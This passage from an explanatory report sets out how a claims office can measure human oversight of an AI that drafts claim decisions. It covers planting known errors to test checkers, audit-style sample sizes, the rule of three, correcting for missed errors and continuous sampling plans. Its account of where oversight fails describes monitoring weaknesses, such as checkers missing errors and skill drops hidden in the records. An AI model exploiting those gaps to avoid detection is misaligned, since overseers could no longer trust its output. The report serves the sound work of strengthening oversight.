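4. Leave things out as well as putting wrong things in. Seven of Litvak's 100 errors escaped every AI system, and all seven were omissions. A draft that never mentions the customer's second damaged room may contain no false statement, and a checker will notice the gap only by going back to the claim.
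5. Have a second expert confirm that the draft is wrong in the intended way and in no other. In Houston, the quality division once contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both.
6. Make the planted draft look ordinary. It needs a plausible claim number and date, the usual attachments and a place in the normal queue. Scatter planted errors at random, because a cluster is easier to recognise and one catch may briefly sharpen the checker's eye for the next.
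7. Block the release before the draft enters the queue. A marker that checkers can't see should stop both the letter and the payment, whatever the checker decides. Try the block on a harmless draft first, and each month confirm that the number of planted drafts withdrawn equals the number put in.
8. Keep planted drafts out of the office's other figures, including its estimate of the AI's error rate, and out of any data that goes back to the AI's supplier.
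9. Count a catch only if the checker gives the right reason. Afterwards, show the checker the error and record the result. Retire planted errors that nearly everyone catches or that checkers have started to recognise.

The measured detection rate can depend heavily on the mix of errors the office plants, so making them all moderately difficult can give a misleading result. Suppose the checkers catch 90% of wrong sums and 30% of misread exclusions. If the office plants equal numbers of each, it will measure a detection rate of 60%. But if four-fifths of the AI's real errors are misread exclusions, the true rate is 42%. The office should therefore report a rate for each kind of error and weight the rates by how common each kind seems to be in real work. When real errors are rare, it won't know that mix well, so it should try several plausible mixes and report the range.

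Experts' guesses about difficulty aren't enough either. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed one silent defect 75% of the time and another only 8%, a difference the pilot sessions hadn't revealed. Airport researchers measure an image's difficulty as the share of its appearances in which screeners missed it. The office can do the same for a planted error once several checkers have seen it.

The office should plant correct drafts too. Ordinary drafts already provide a rough false alarm rate, because nearly all of them are right, but somebody has to settle every flag, and the answer may be disputable. For a planted correct draft, the office has settled the answer in advance. These drafts also test the disguise. If checkers flag them more often than ordinary drafts, they have probably learned to recognise the planting process. Houston's blood-alcohol section plants negative cases too. *Implementation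 of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* reports 317 blind cases, 89 of them negative.

### How many it takes

Suppose the team catches 60 of 100 planted errors. By chance, a team with a somewhat higher or lower detection rate could have got the same result. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of rates that fit it:

$$\frac{\hat d+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat d(1-\hat d)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

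Here n is the number of planted errors, d̂ is the share caught, and z is 1.96 for the usual 95% confidence. If checkers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the range runs from about 50% to 69%. This range accounts only for chance variation. If the planted errors are easier to catch than real ones, the whole range is too high.

The time this takes depends on how many errors the office plants. With 200 real drafts a month, four planted errors make up about 2% of the drafts the checkers read, and 22 make up about 10%. The table shows how long the office needs if the team catches 60% of them.

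| Planted errors | Likely range of d | Months at 4 a month | Months at 22 a month | Months for each checker, if the team gets 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 39–78% | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 50 | 46–72% | 13 | 2 | 11 |
| 100 | 50–69% | 25 | 5 | 23 |
| 400 | 55–65% | 100 | 18 | 91 |

At four a month, the office would wait more than two years for a figure that might be out of date by then, but at 22 a month it would wait less than five months. The extra reading would take the whole team less than two hours a month. Making the planted errors would take more time. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like Houston's needs at least two full-time staff, though a draft letter is easier to make than a bag of evidence.

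Planting 22 errors a month also lets the office notice a fall in the detection rate sooner than it could from catches of real errors. The office could investigate whenever the team catches eight or fewer planted errors in a month. If the detection rate is still 60%, this will happen by chance about once in four years, but if the rate has halved to 30%, it will happen in about 81% of months.

With 22 planted errors a month, though, about one draft in ten is wrong, compared with one in 1,000 in real work, so the result applies to checkers who meet errors fairly often. If the office measures for five months and then stops planting errors, it can't assume that checkers will keep catching them at the same rate.

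Measuring one checker takes five times as long as measuring the team of five. If the team gets 22 planted errors a month, each checker sees about four and needs nearly two years to see 100. If the team gets four a month, each checker needs more than ten years. The office should therefore pool the results to judge whether its checking works. But pooling can hide a serious problem, because a team average of 60% could mean that four checkers catch 70% of the errors they see and one catches 20%.

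Comparing individuals fairly takes a lot of data. Psychologists describe the quality of such a comparison by its reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them and not from chance. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

$$r_k=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Buser and colleagues found that this formula fitted the airport's data well. On average, screeners needed 125 projected items for a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a rough first indication. They needed 214 for 0.8, the minimum the researchers recommend when the score has consequences for the person, and 481 for 0.9. At about four planted errors a month, a claims checker would take around nine years to see 481. The exact numbers would differ in claims work, but the office can't discipline anyone over a few missed planted errors.

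The most common objection to planted errors is that they are a form of secret surveillance. The objection is strong when a manager uses three misses in a quarter to decide somebody's future, because three misses are very little evidence of how well someone checks. It is much weaker when the checkers know about the programme, the office publishes only team results, and a miss leads to a conversation about the error. Houston's analysts also benefit from the tests, because they can cite the results when a lawyer questions their competence in court.

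To measure how well one checker catches errors, the office can give that person a separate test, outside the live queue and with their knowledge. Fifty wrong drafts and 50 correct ones take about eight hours to read, which the office can spread over several weeks. A checker who catches 20% of errors would find about ten of the 50 wrong drafts, while one who catches 70% would find about 35, so a test of this size would identify the weak checker in the pooled example.

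An open test measures what people can do when they know that half the drafts may be wrong, so the office shouldn't report the score as its detection rate. It is more useful to compare the score with how many of the hidden planted errors the team finds in the queue, provided that both use the same kinds of error. If the team does badly on both, its members probably lack the skill, and the manager should start with more practice or training. If they do well on the open test but badly in the queue, they know how to find the errors, and the manager should look at their attention, their effort and how much evidence they want before they flag a draft.

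## Setting how many outputs to check

Planted errors test how well the checkers catch mistakes, but to estimate how often the AI makes them, the office has to check a random sample of real drafts. Almost all of those checks find nothing wrong, so the office has to work out what it can claim about the AI after several months without finding an error. Financial auditors face the same problem, because they also check a small sample of a large set of records and usually find no errors.

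### How auditors turn a sample into a claim

Suppose a company's rules say that a manager must approve each payment. An auditor can't read every payment voucher, so the auditor checks a sample, counts the vouchers without an approval and draws a conclusion about all of them. Before checking, the auditor chooses a tolerable error rate, which is the highest rate the auditor would accept. The auditor also chooses a risk of wrongly accepting, which is the chance that the sample would pass even if the error rate across all the vouchers were that high. The confidence level is 100% minus this risk.

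Auditors of companies listed in the United States must follow *AS 2315*, a standard from their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, when they sample. An auditor testing a control such as payment approval must set the sample size by considering the tolerable error rate, the likely error rate and the acceptable risk. Every item must have a chance of entering the sample, and an item that the auditor can't check ordinarily counts as an error. Afterwards, the auditor must allow for the possibility that the sample has a lower error rate than the whole, and consider what caused any errors. *AS 2315* doesn't prescribe a sample size or require statistical sampling. In its example, the tolerable rate is 5%, and an auditor who finds no errors in 60 items may conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5% is acceptably low, but two errors may make that risk too high.

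*Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, gives sample sizes for auditors. It is advice, though members may have to justify departing from it if someone challenges their work. With no errors expected and a 5% risk of wrongly accepting the error rate as tolerable, an auditor needs to check 149 items for a tolerable rate of 2%, 59 for 5% and 29 for 10%. For a tolerable rate of 5%, the sample grows from 59 items to 93 if the auditor expects about 1% to be wrong, and to 361 if they expect 3%.

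Planning for no errors is called discovery sampling, and it suits cases where errors are rare and finding even one would matter. *Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling*, a report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes the auditor's attitude as innocent until proven guilty. A client might ask how many of 1,000 items the auditor must inspect to be 95% confident that no more than ten are defective, and the report notes that clients sometimes balk at a number like 300.

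The claims office can use the auditors' method, but it needs a lower tolerable rate than they usually set. The inspector general's office at the US housing department lets its auditors accept 5% to 10% (HUD OIG, 2011). In the claims office, 5% would be 500 wrong decisions a month. Auditors can accept such high rates partly because they have other evidence about the accounts, and partly because a payment made without an approval may still be proper, whereas a wrong refusal has already harmed the customer.

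### The rule of three

If a share p of the drafts is wrong, a draft picked by chance is right with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all right with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The chance of finding at least one wrong draft is therefore 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, the formula behind FSIS's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020), a table from the US food inspection service. For 95% confidence, we want the error rate at which a clean sample would happen only one time in 20:

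$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a random sample of n outputs contains no errors, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. At a higher error rate, the sample would have contained an error more than 95% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). They took it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and advised using it for more than 30 patients. For 90% confidence the 3 becomes 2.3, and for 99% it becomes 4.6.

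The result is only an upper limit on the error rate. After 300 clean checks by perfect checkers, the rate could be anything from zero to about 1%. Estimating a rare rate takes far more checks. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, calculates that a vet who expects 15% of cattle to have been infected needs to test 545 of them to get within a fifth of the true figure. By the same formula, estimating an error rate of 1 in 1,000 that precisely takes about 96,000 checks. Showing that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 checks, if none of them finds an error.

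### Correcting for missed errors

All of this assumes that checkers will recognize a wrong draft when they look at one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before relying on a count of zero. For the claims office, the equivalent measure of thoroughness is the detection rate, the share of the wrong drafts checked that checkers recognize as wrong.

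Vets have worked out the correction, because they have to show that a herd or a country is free of a disease with tests that miss some infected animals. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* gives the chance that a random test comes back positive. Applied to drafts, that chance is p × d plus (1 − p) times the false alarm rate, and for the claims office nearly all of it comes from false alarms. But as Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, point out, when an infection is rare, vets follow up every positive until they know whether it is real. The false alarms then drop out. If the office does the same with its flags, a check counts as clean unless it leads to a confirmed error, and the chance of a confirmed error is p × d. Putting this in place of p gives

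$$n \approx \frac{3}{p\,d}$$

To support a claim that at most 1 in 1,000 outputs contains an error, the office needs about 3,000 checks that find no errors if its checkers are perfect, and 5,000 if they catch 60% of errors. If it measured the 60% with 100 planted errors, the true rate could be as low as 50%, so it is safer to plan for 6,000 checks. At 200 checks a month, 5,000 checks take 25 months. The team will also raise about 50 false alarms in that time, and someone has to review each one. If that person wrongly dismisses one in ten of the real errors the checkers flag, the effective detection rate falls to 54% and the number of checks needed rises to about 5,600.

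The same correction applies to AI test records. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) calculated how many records with no flaws found are needed to rule out flaws in 5% or more of AI agents' records. They need about 75 if a person catches 80% of the flaws, and about 120 if an AI scanner catches half.

If an office ignores the correction and checks only 3,000 outputs, with checkers who miss four errors in ten, an AI with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 will pass 17% of the time instead of 5%. The more errors the checkers miss, the easier it is to pass, and a team that approves everything unread will produce a clean sample every time. The PCAOB counts missed errors under "nonsampling risk", in a paragraph whose amended version takes effect on 15 December 2026. The existing text treats this risk as something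 that good planning and supervision can make negligible, but it isn't negligible when checkers miss this many errors.

### A test that a good system usually fails

Suppose the AI's true error rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, so the office's claim is true. In 5,000 random checks, the team will catch three errors on average, and the chance that it catches none is only 5%. The office would therefore spend 25 months and about 417 hours of reading on a test it had a 95% chance of failing.

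This result is expected, because the office set a 5% risk of accepting an AI whose true error rate is at the claimed ceiling, and this AI's rate is at the ceiling. If the true error rate is r times the ceiling, the chance of finding no errors in the sample is about e<sup>−3r</sup>. For an even chance of passing, an AI's error rate must be less than a quarter of the ceiling, and for a 95% chance it must be about 1/58 of the ceiling.

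The office could instead test a weaker claim. Showing that at most 1 in 200 decisions are wrong takes only 1,000 checks that find no errors, or five months' work, and the same AI passes about 55% of the time. But this much weaker claim allows up to 50 wrong decisions a month. Before it starts, the office should decide whether it could accept that many and estimate how likely the AI is to pass if it is as good as the office believes. A failed test doesn't by itself show that the AI is bad. The PCAOB regards wrongly rejecting something sound as a matter of efficiency, because further audit work would ordinarily correct the mistake, but that is less reassuring when the further work takes another two years.

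Some statisticians would say the office plans too many checks because it ignores what it already knows. The Livermore report on discovery sampling argues that the standard method hides a very pessimistic assumption, and that auditors who use other information about the inventory can inspect far fewer items. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes a similar case for Bayesian methods, which start from a stated belief about the error rate and update it with the sample. Even starting beliefs meant to be neutral can lead to different sample sizes. One standard choice gives almost exactly the rule of three, while another, the Jeffreys prior, replaces the 3 with 1.9 and would let the office stop at 3,200 checks instead of 5,000.

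Prior knowledge can also count against the AI. *Confidence Probability versus Detection Probability*, another Livermore report, warns that the chance of catching a bad inventory isn't the same as the confidence one should have in an inventory that passes. Suppose nine in ten of the available AI systems have an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and the tenth has a rate of 1 in 10,000. The 5,000-check test would pass few of the worse systems, but they are so common that they would still make up nearly 40% of those that passed. An office's prior knowledge comes mostly from the supplier's test results and the record of earlier versions. Neither shows how the current version performs on this office's claims, so it seems safer to use them to choose a realistic claim about the error rate than to cut the number of checks.

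### When a check turns up an error

If the office has caught one error, the question becomes which error rate would produce at most one catch only 5% of the time. With m as the average number of catches, that means solving

$$e^{-m}(1+m) = 0.05$$

which gives m = 4.74, so 4.74 takes the place of 3. For two errors it is 6.3. An AICPA table, reprinted in McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, shows the same pattern for 500 items. The ceiling is 0.6% with no errors, 1.0% with one and 1.3% with two.

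If the claims office caught one error in its 5,000 checks, the upper limit on the error rate would therefore rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630. The office could then no longer claim that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000, even though its best estimate would be 1 in 3,000.

A manager who carries on to 7,900 checks at this point, the number at which one error is still compatible with "at most 1 in 1,000", gives the AI a second chance and raises the risk of wrongly accepting its work from 5% to about 7.6%. The office therefore has to decide in advance how many errors it will allow. The AICPA guide also covers sequential or "stop-or-go" plans, in which each step depends on the results of the one before.

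Planning from the start to allow an error is often worthwhile. For the claim "at most 1 in 200", the office could plan 1,580 checks and allow one error. That takes eight months instead of five, but an AI with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass 75% of the time instead of 55%. Under any plan, somebody should find out why the error happened. If the AI misreads a clause that appears in hundreds of policies, nobody should dismiss the error because the plan allowed one.

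AI judges might reduce the number of human checks needed. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method that combines the verdicts of AI judges with human checks of a random share of the outputs. Its guarantees held even when the researchers biased the judges, made their mistakes overlap heavily, or had them all fail on the same cases, about 8% of the total. The guarantees depend on the random human checks, and better judges only reduce how many are needed. The results also stay valid however often someone looks at them, so a manager could review them every month.

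The method treats the human verdict as correct, though, so an office whose checkers miss 40% of errors would still have to adjust for the missed ones. The savings may also be small when errors are very rare. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether AI sessions had succeeded or failed, and was right about 82% of the time. At that accuracy, it would mislabel about 1,800 of the office's 10,000 monthly drafts, when only ten of the 10,000 are wrong.

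### Why the share checked says little

The formula includes the number of checks but not the total number of decisions, although companies often describe their checking as a percentage, as in "we review 2% of decisions". In one of the AICPA's examples, an auditor needs 93 items whether the population is 5,000 or 100,000. Population size makes a real difference only when it is small, with 87 items needed for a population of 500 and 45 for a population of 50.

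An insurer that issues a million decisions a month and checks 2% of them reads 20,000. If its checkers would catch 60% of the errors in those decisions and they find none, it can claim an error rate of at most 1 in 4,000 after one month. An office that issues 500 decisions a month and also checks 2% reads only ten, and even if all ten are clean, 43% of its decisions could still be wrong. The claims office would need 5,000 clean checks whether it issued 250,000 decisions over the 25 months or ten times as many. To make the claim about one month's 10,000 decisions alone, it would need about 4,300.

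An office that wants to draw a separate conclusion about one part of its work, such as storm damage, needs enough checks of that part, however many windscreen claims it has checked. Drafts that people check for a special reason, as when they check every refusal, don't count towards the total because they weren't chosen at random. The conclusion then covers only the decisions that the office sampled.

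The office should pick the claims it checks from the register of incoming claims, not from a list of the AI's drafts. If the AI closes some claims as duplicates without drafting a decision, a sample of drafts won't include any that it closed by mistake. The PCAOB similarly warns that an auditor can't find missing entries by sampling the recorded ones.

### Why a new version restarts the count

All 5,000 checks have to be of the same system. If the supplier replaces the model after 20 months, the office has 4,000 clean checks of an AI that it no longer uses. The AICPA tells auditors to weigh last year's results in light of changes in the company's systems and staff. A new model or a new set of instructions to the AI changes what the office is testing, and a rewritten policy can have the same effect.

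With an update every six months, the office completes 1,200 checks per version, so it can never show more than that the error rate of the version in use is at most 1 in 240. Combining checks from several versions gives a claim about their average error rate over the whole period, which could be low even if the new version is bad, because the old one was good.

A test result goes out of date even without an announced update. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) studies calibration, meaning how well an AI's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Wang calculates how long a verification lasts by dividing the error one can tolerate by the speed at which the system drifts. The same calculation can be applied to the error rate. If the office can tolerate a rise of 1 in 1,000 and the AI gets worse by 1 in 10,000 each month, a result is good for ten months. The test takes 25 months, which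 is longer than its result stays valid.

The office can do the checks faster. Five people who did nothing else could read 5,000 drafts in a little over two weeks, so the office could do much of its checking right after an update. It can also run the new version on claims it has already checked and compare the decisions and amounts, so that people can focus on those that changed. This saves a lot of reading, but any error the checkers missed the first time will probably be missed again, and claims from the next storm may not resemble the old ones.

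### Errors that come in clusters

The formula treats each check as separate evidence. That assumption fails if the office picks drafts in batches, for example by taking 40 from each of five days in the month. Drafts from the same day may be affected by the same storm, policy or system fault, so the fortieth adds less information than the first. The AICPA gives the extreme case of an auditor who reads every voucher from three days of the year. That counts as a sample of three out of 250 working days, however many vouchers there were.

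Stevenson gives the usual correction, the design effect, by which one multiplies the sample size:

$$D = 1+(b-1)\rho$$

Here b is the number of items checked from each batch, and ρ measures how alike items in the same batch are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). With b = 40 and a ρ of only 0.05, D is 2.95. The month's 200 checks then give as much information as about 68 independent checks, and the 5,000 checks needed rise to 14,750. An office that has found no errors can't estimate ρ from its own checks, so it is better to avoid the problem by picking each draft separately, from across the whole month.

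Picking outputs separately doesn't help with errors that arrive all at once. Suppose the AI makes no mistakes for 24 months and then misreads a new storm clause in 250 of the next month's 10,000 decisions. Before that month, the office has found no errors in 4,800 checks, so it can claim an error rate of at most 1 in 960. That claim is true of the past, but 1 in 40 of the next month's decisions is wrong. That month's checks have about a 95% chance of catching at least one of these errors, though many of the decision letters may already have gone out.

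Checkers' misses can cluster too. The formula assumes that a checker has a 60% chance of catching each wrong draft, independently of the others. But a team's 60% might mean that it always catches six out of ten kinds of error and never catches the other four. If all of the AI's errors are of one kind, there is a 40% chance that the team can't see any of them, and 50,000 checks would be no better than 5,000. It is safer to use the detection rate for the kind of error that worries the office most. If the team catches only 30% of misread exclusions, supporting a claim of "at most 1 in 1,000" takes 10,000 checks.

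### How many checks each claim needs

The table gives the number of random checks needed for each claim at 95% confidence if none of them leads to a confirmed error. An office that wants to allow one confirmed error needs about 1.6 times as many checks. The last column shows how often an AI with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass if the office has estimated its detection rate correctly.

| Claim: at most | d = 100% | d = 80% | d = 60% | d = 50% | d = 30% | Months at 200 a month, d = 60% | Chance of passing |
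|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 60 | 75 | 100 | 120 | 200 | 0.5 | 94% |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 375 | 500 | 600 | 1,000 | 2.5 | 74% |
| 1 in 200 | 600 | 750 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 2,000 | 5 | 55% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,750 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 | 25 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 37,500 | 50,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 | 250 | Almost none |

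## Choosing which outputs to check and when to check more

Factory inspectors usually check more after they find defects and less after a long run of good results, following rules set in advance. The claims office could use similar rules instead of checking a fixed number of random drafts, such as 200 a month. It could check very few drafts while its AI does well and go back to checking all of them when it does badly.

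### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Factory sampling of this kind began in the Bell Telephone system. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) used probability theory to decide whether to accept a batch of goods while keeping the cost of inspection low. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* explains the need for sampling with the example of bullets tested by the US military in the Second World War. The military had to test some bullets to reduce the risk of failures in battle, but testing every bullet would have left none to ship.

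Girshick (1948), in *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production*, explains how Dodge and Romig's plan works. An inspector checks a random sample from the batch. If the sample passes, the whole batch goes out as it is. If it fails, inspectors check every item in the batch and replace the defective ones. Very bad batches leave the factory in good condition because they nearly always fail the sample check, and inspectors then replace their defective items.

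The strictest plans accept a batch only if the sample contains no defects. Suppose the claims office treats each month as a batch, checks 200 drafts and reads the other 9,800 if it confirms a single error. With checkers who catch 60% of errors, a month with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 passes 89% of the time, and a month with a rate of 1 in 100 still passes 30% of the time. If the office allows one error, those pass rates rise to 99% and 66%. The strictness of a zero-defect rule also depends on the sample size. With only 20 checks and no errors allowed, the month with the 1 in 100 rate would pass 89% of the time.

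### Rules for changing the level of checking

Two widely used standards, ISO 2859-1 and the American ANSI/ASQ Z1.4, add rules for switching between levels of inspection. Both descend from the US military standard MIL-STD-105. Inspection starts at the normal level. Tightened inspection applies a stricter test to each batch, and reduced inspection uses a smaller sample. The table is based on the charts in SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* and *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)*.

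| Change | ISO 2859-1 | MIL-STD-105E and Z1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two batches fail out of five or fewer in a row | Two batches fail out of five in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Five in a row pass | Five in a row pass |
| Normal to reduced | A running score, which good batches raise, reaches 30 | Ten in a row pass |
| Reduced to normal | One batch fails | One batch fails |
| Stop inspecting and fix the process | Five batches fail during tightened inspection | Five batches in a row stay on tightened inspection |

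ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2025), the final draft of the edition published in 2026, covers records and administrative procedures as well as goods, so claims decisions are within its scope. It relies partly on the "economic and psychological pressure" that rejected batches put on a producer. This pressure doesn't affect an AI system, though it might affect the supplier if the contract makes rejected batches expensive. The equivalent of stopping inspection would be to stop using the AI for the affected kind of claim until somebody has fixed the fault, and this requires people who can still settle those claims themselves.

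The draft also adds skip-lot inspection, which Dodge introduced in 1955. Once the producer and the product have both qualified and ten batches in a row have met the criteria, inspectors check only two in every five batches, chosen at random, and accept the rest without checking them. Boarnet and Powell (2025) argue in *Confidence-Based Skip-Lot Sampling* that an ammunition maker with a long record of high quality may be testing its product far more than it needs to. Skipping batches is reasonable for ammunition, because a measuring gauge doesn't get worse when it isn't used. But claims checkers might get worse without practice, and an office that skips three batches in five takes away three-fifths of that practice.

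Batches also suit claims badly because customers can't wait a month for a letter, so the office would have to use daily batches, with about ten checks in each. If the error rate rose to 1 in 100, the office would wait nearly five months on average before two failures moved it to tightened inspection, compared with about three months using monthly batches. The wait is longer with daily batches because two failures seldom fall within the same five days.

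### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

In 1943 Dodge published a plan that needs no batches. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, sets out its rules and formulas. For the claims office, the plan would work like this:

1. Check every draft until i drafts in a row turn out to be right. This number is the clearance run.
2. Then check only a share f of the drafts, picked by chance.
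3. As soon as a check confirms an error, return to step 1.

The checkers correct every error they find. If the error rate stays at p, each period of full checking lasts on average

$$u = \frac{1-(1-p)^i}{p\,(1-p)^i}$$

drafts, because every error restarts the count. Each period of sampling lasts on average v = 1/(fp) drafts, because checkers look at a share f of them and a share p of those are wrong. The average share of drafts that people check is then

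$$F = \frac{u+fv}{u+v} = \frac{f}{f+(1-f)(1-p)^i}$$

Suppose the checking rate is 2% and the clearance run is 500. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 drafts, sampling lasts 50,000 drafts on average, or five months, and full checking lasts about 650, so people check about 3% of all drafts. If the error rate rises to 1 in 100, sampling lasts only 5,000 drafts and full checking about 15,000, so people check about 76%. This tenfold rise in the error rate makes the office check 23 times as much, without anybody having to decide on the increase.

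All of this requires checkers who never miss an error. Australia's agriculture department uses Dodge's plan on low-risk imports. Decrouez and Robinson study the plan in *Bias-Corrected Estimation in Continuous Sampling Plans* and assume perfect inspection, though they call this unlikely in practice. They expect their results on estimating the error rate to hold anyway. The share of drafts checked is much more sensitive to missed errors, because only errors that a checker catches can trigger full checking or restart the count. The error rate p in the formula therefore becomes p × d, where d is the share of errors caught. At an error rate of 1 in 100, checkers who catch 60% of errors check about 29% of the drafts instead of 76%.

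| Error rate | Share checked, d = 100% | Share checked, d = 60% | Share checked, d = 30% | Escaped errors a month, d = 100% | Escaped errors, d = 60% | Escaped errors, d = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.3% | 2.7% | 2.3% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 76% | 29% | 8% | 24 | 82 | 97 |
| 1 in 20 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 0 | 200 | 354 |

If checkers catch every error, Dodge's plan limits the average number of errors that escape. With these settings, the limit is about 43 in 10,000 decisions, reached when the AI's error rate is about 1 in 160. At higher error rates, people check so much that fewer errors escape. If checkers miss four errors in ten, there is no such limit, because that share escapes even when people read everything.

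The records also don't reveal a fall in the checkers' skill. If the AI is wrong once in 100 times and the detection rate drops from 60% to 30%, the team confirms fewer errors and spends less time on full checking. A manager who looked only at those figures would conclude that the AI had improved. The lower detection rate also delays the alarm. After the AI's error rate rises to 1 in 100, the team takes 50 days on average to confirm the first error, instead of 25. The office can discover the fall in skill only by testing the checkers, for example with planted errors.

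An office that has measured its detection rate can partly make up for the misses by dividing both the clearance run and the checking rate by it. With a detection rate of 60%, the clearance run becomes 833 drafts and the checking rate becomes 3.3%. This roughly restores the original alarm, and at an error rate of 1 in 100, people check about 84% of the drafts. But they still miss four in ten of the errors in the drafts they check, so about 50 wrong decisions a month go out, compared with 24 for perfect checkers under the original settings.

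### Running the plan in an office

Someone has to confirm that a flagged draft contains an error before the flag counts. The office's checkers wrongly flag 1% of correct drafts. If every flag restarted the clearance run, the team would be checking about 81% of the drafts even if only 1 in 1,000 had an error. Planted errors shouldn't restart the run either.

The office also needs people who are free to do the extra work. Checking 200 drafts takes about 17 hours a month, while checking all 10,000 is full-time work for five people. If the office has moved four of them to other jobs, it can't carry out step 1. It would then have to hold the letters back or break its own rule, and it is better to decide which before an alarm.

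At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the five checkers would have to return to full checking about once every eight months, and it would take them about 49 hours on average. That may seem like too much work for one confirmed error. Dodge and a colleague later proposed a milder version, CSP-2, in which inspectors return to full checking only if they find a second defect within a set number of further sampled items. If that number is 500 and the error rate is 1 in 100, the claims office would check about 17% of its drafts instead of 29%. Another version, CSP-3, has inspectors check the next four items after any defect, in case several defects occur close together.

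Later authors added more levels and counters, but an office has good reason to stay with the original. ASQ, the American quality society, records Dodge's own advice: "If you want a method or system used, keep it simple!"

The plan suits a new AI version because it begins with full checking. The office could return to step 1 after every update and read roughly a day's output. However, if checkers who catch 60% of errors find none in a clearance run of 500 drafts, then by the rule of three the office can conclude only that the error rate is at most 1 in 100.

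The office shouldn't estimate the AI's error rate by dividing the errors found under this plan by the drafts checked. Decrouez and Robinson show that this figure is biased if the office calculates it at the end of a cycle, because the results determine when checking stops. For example, a period of sampling always ends when checkers find an error. They offer a correction, but the office can avoid the problem by using a separate random sample whose size doesn't depend on what the checkers find.

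### Random checks and targeted checks

Besides its random checks, the office has reason to read every refusal and every very large payment. It may also want to check drafts that involve a policy the AI has never handled or in which the AI reports low confidence. These targeted checks find more errors per hour than random ones and protect more customers.

Targeted checks don't show how often the AI is wrong overall. Suppose the office checks the 200 drafts in which the AI reports the least confidence, and the AI has misread a new storm clause with complete confidence. None of the affected drafts will enter the sample, so the result will look the same whether there are five of them or 500. When targeted checks do find errors, the error rate in the checked drafts is higher than the rate across all drafts, and only random checks can show by how much. Complaints have similar gaps. Dobi, Manickavasagam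 and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, report that at Pinterest, the image-sharing company where they work, confirmed user reports correlate only weakly with how much forbidden content people see.

Pinterest uses a model to score each item for risk, then draws a random sample in which items with higher scores are more likely to appear but every item has some chance. It weights each result by the inverse of the item's chance of selection, so the estimate still represents everything users saw.

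Suppose the claims office's AI marks 1,000 of the month's 10,000 drafts as low-confidence, and six of the ten errors are among them. A simple random sample of 200 drafts contains 0.2 wrong ones on average. If the office instead picks 100 at random from the low-confidence drafts and 100 from the other 9,000, the sample contains 0.64 on average. Dividing 0.64 by 200 would give an error rate more than three times too high. The office therefore counts each sampled low-confidence draft as ten drafts and each of the other sampled drafts as 90. The estimate then averages ten errors, before any correction for errors that checkers miss.

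This method works badly when the risk score is poor. If most errors are among the confident drafts, the estimate depends on a few results that each count 90 times. The office also learns less about those drafts when it finds no errors. If its usual checkers find none in 100 checks, up to 5% of the 9,000 could still be wrong, compared with about 3% if it had spread all 200 checks evenly.

It seems simplest to keep the 200 random checks and add targeted ones. The office might read all 500 refusals and another 100 drafts that are new, costly or low in confidence, which brings the total to about 66 hours a month. The random sample should still include refusals so that it represents all the decisions. Checkers should receive all the drafts in one unlabeled queue, since they may search harder when they know a draft has been judged risky. If money runs short, the office can cut the targeted checks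 and lose some protection, but halving the random checks would double the time needed to support a claim of "at most 1 in 1,000" from 25 months to 50.

The same applies when an AI judge reads every draft and people check only some of its verdicts. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) observes that researchers often compare these judges with experts on whichever cases are convenient and proposes a planned sample of human ratings instead.

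### AI flags in food assistance

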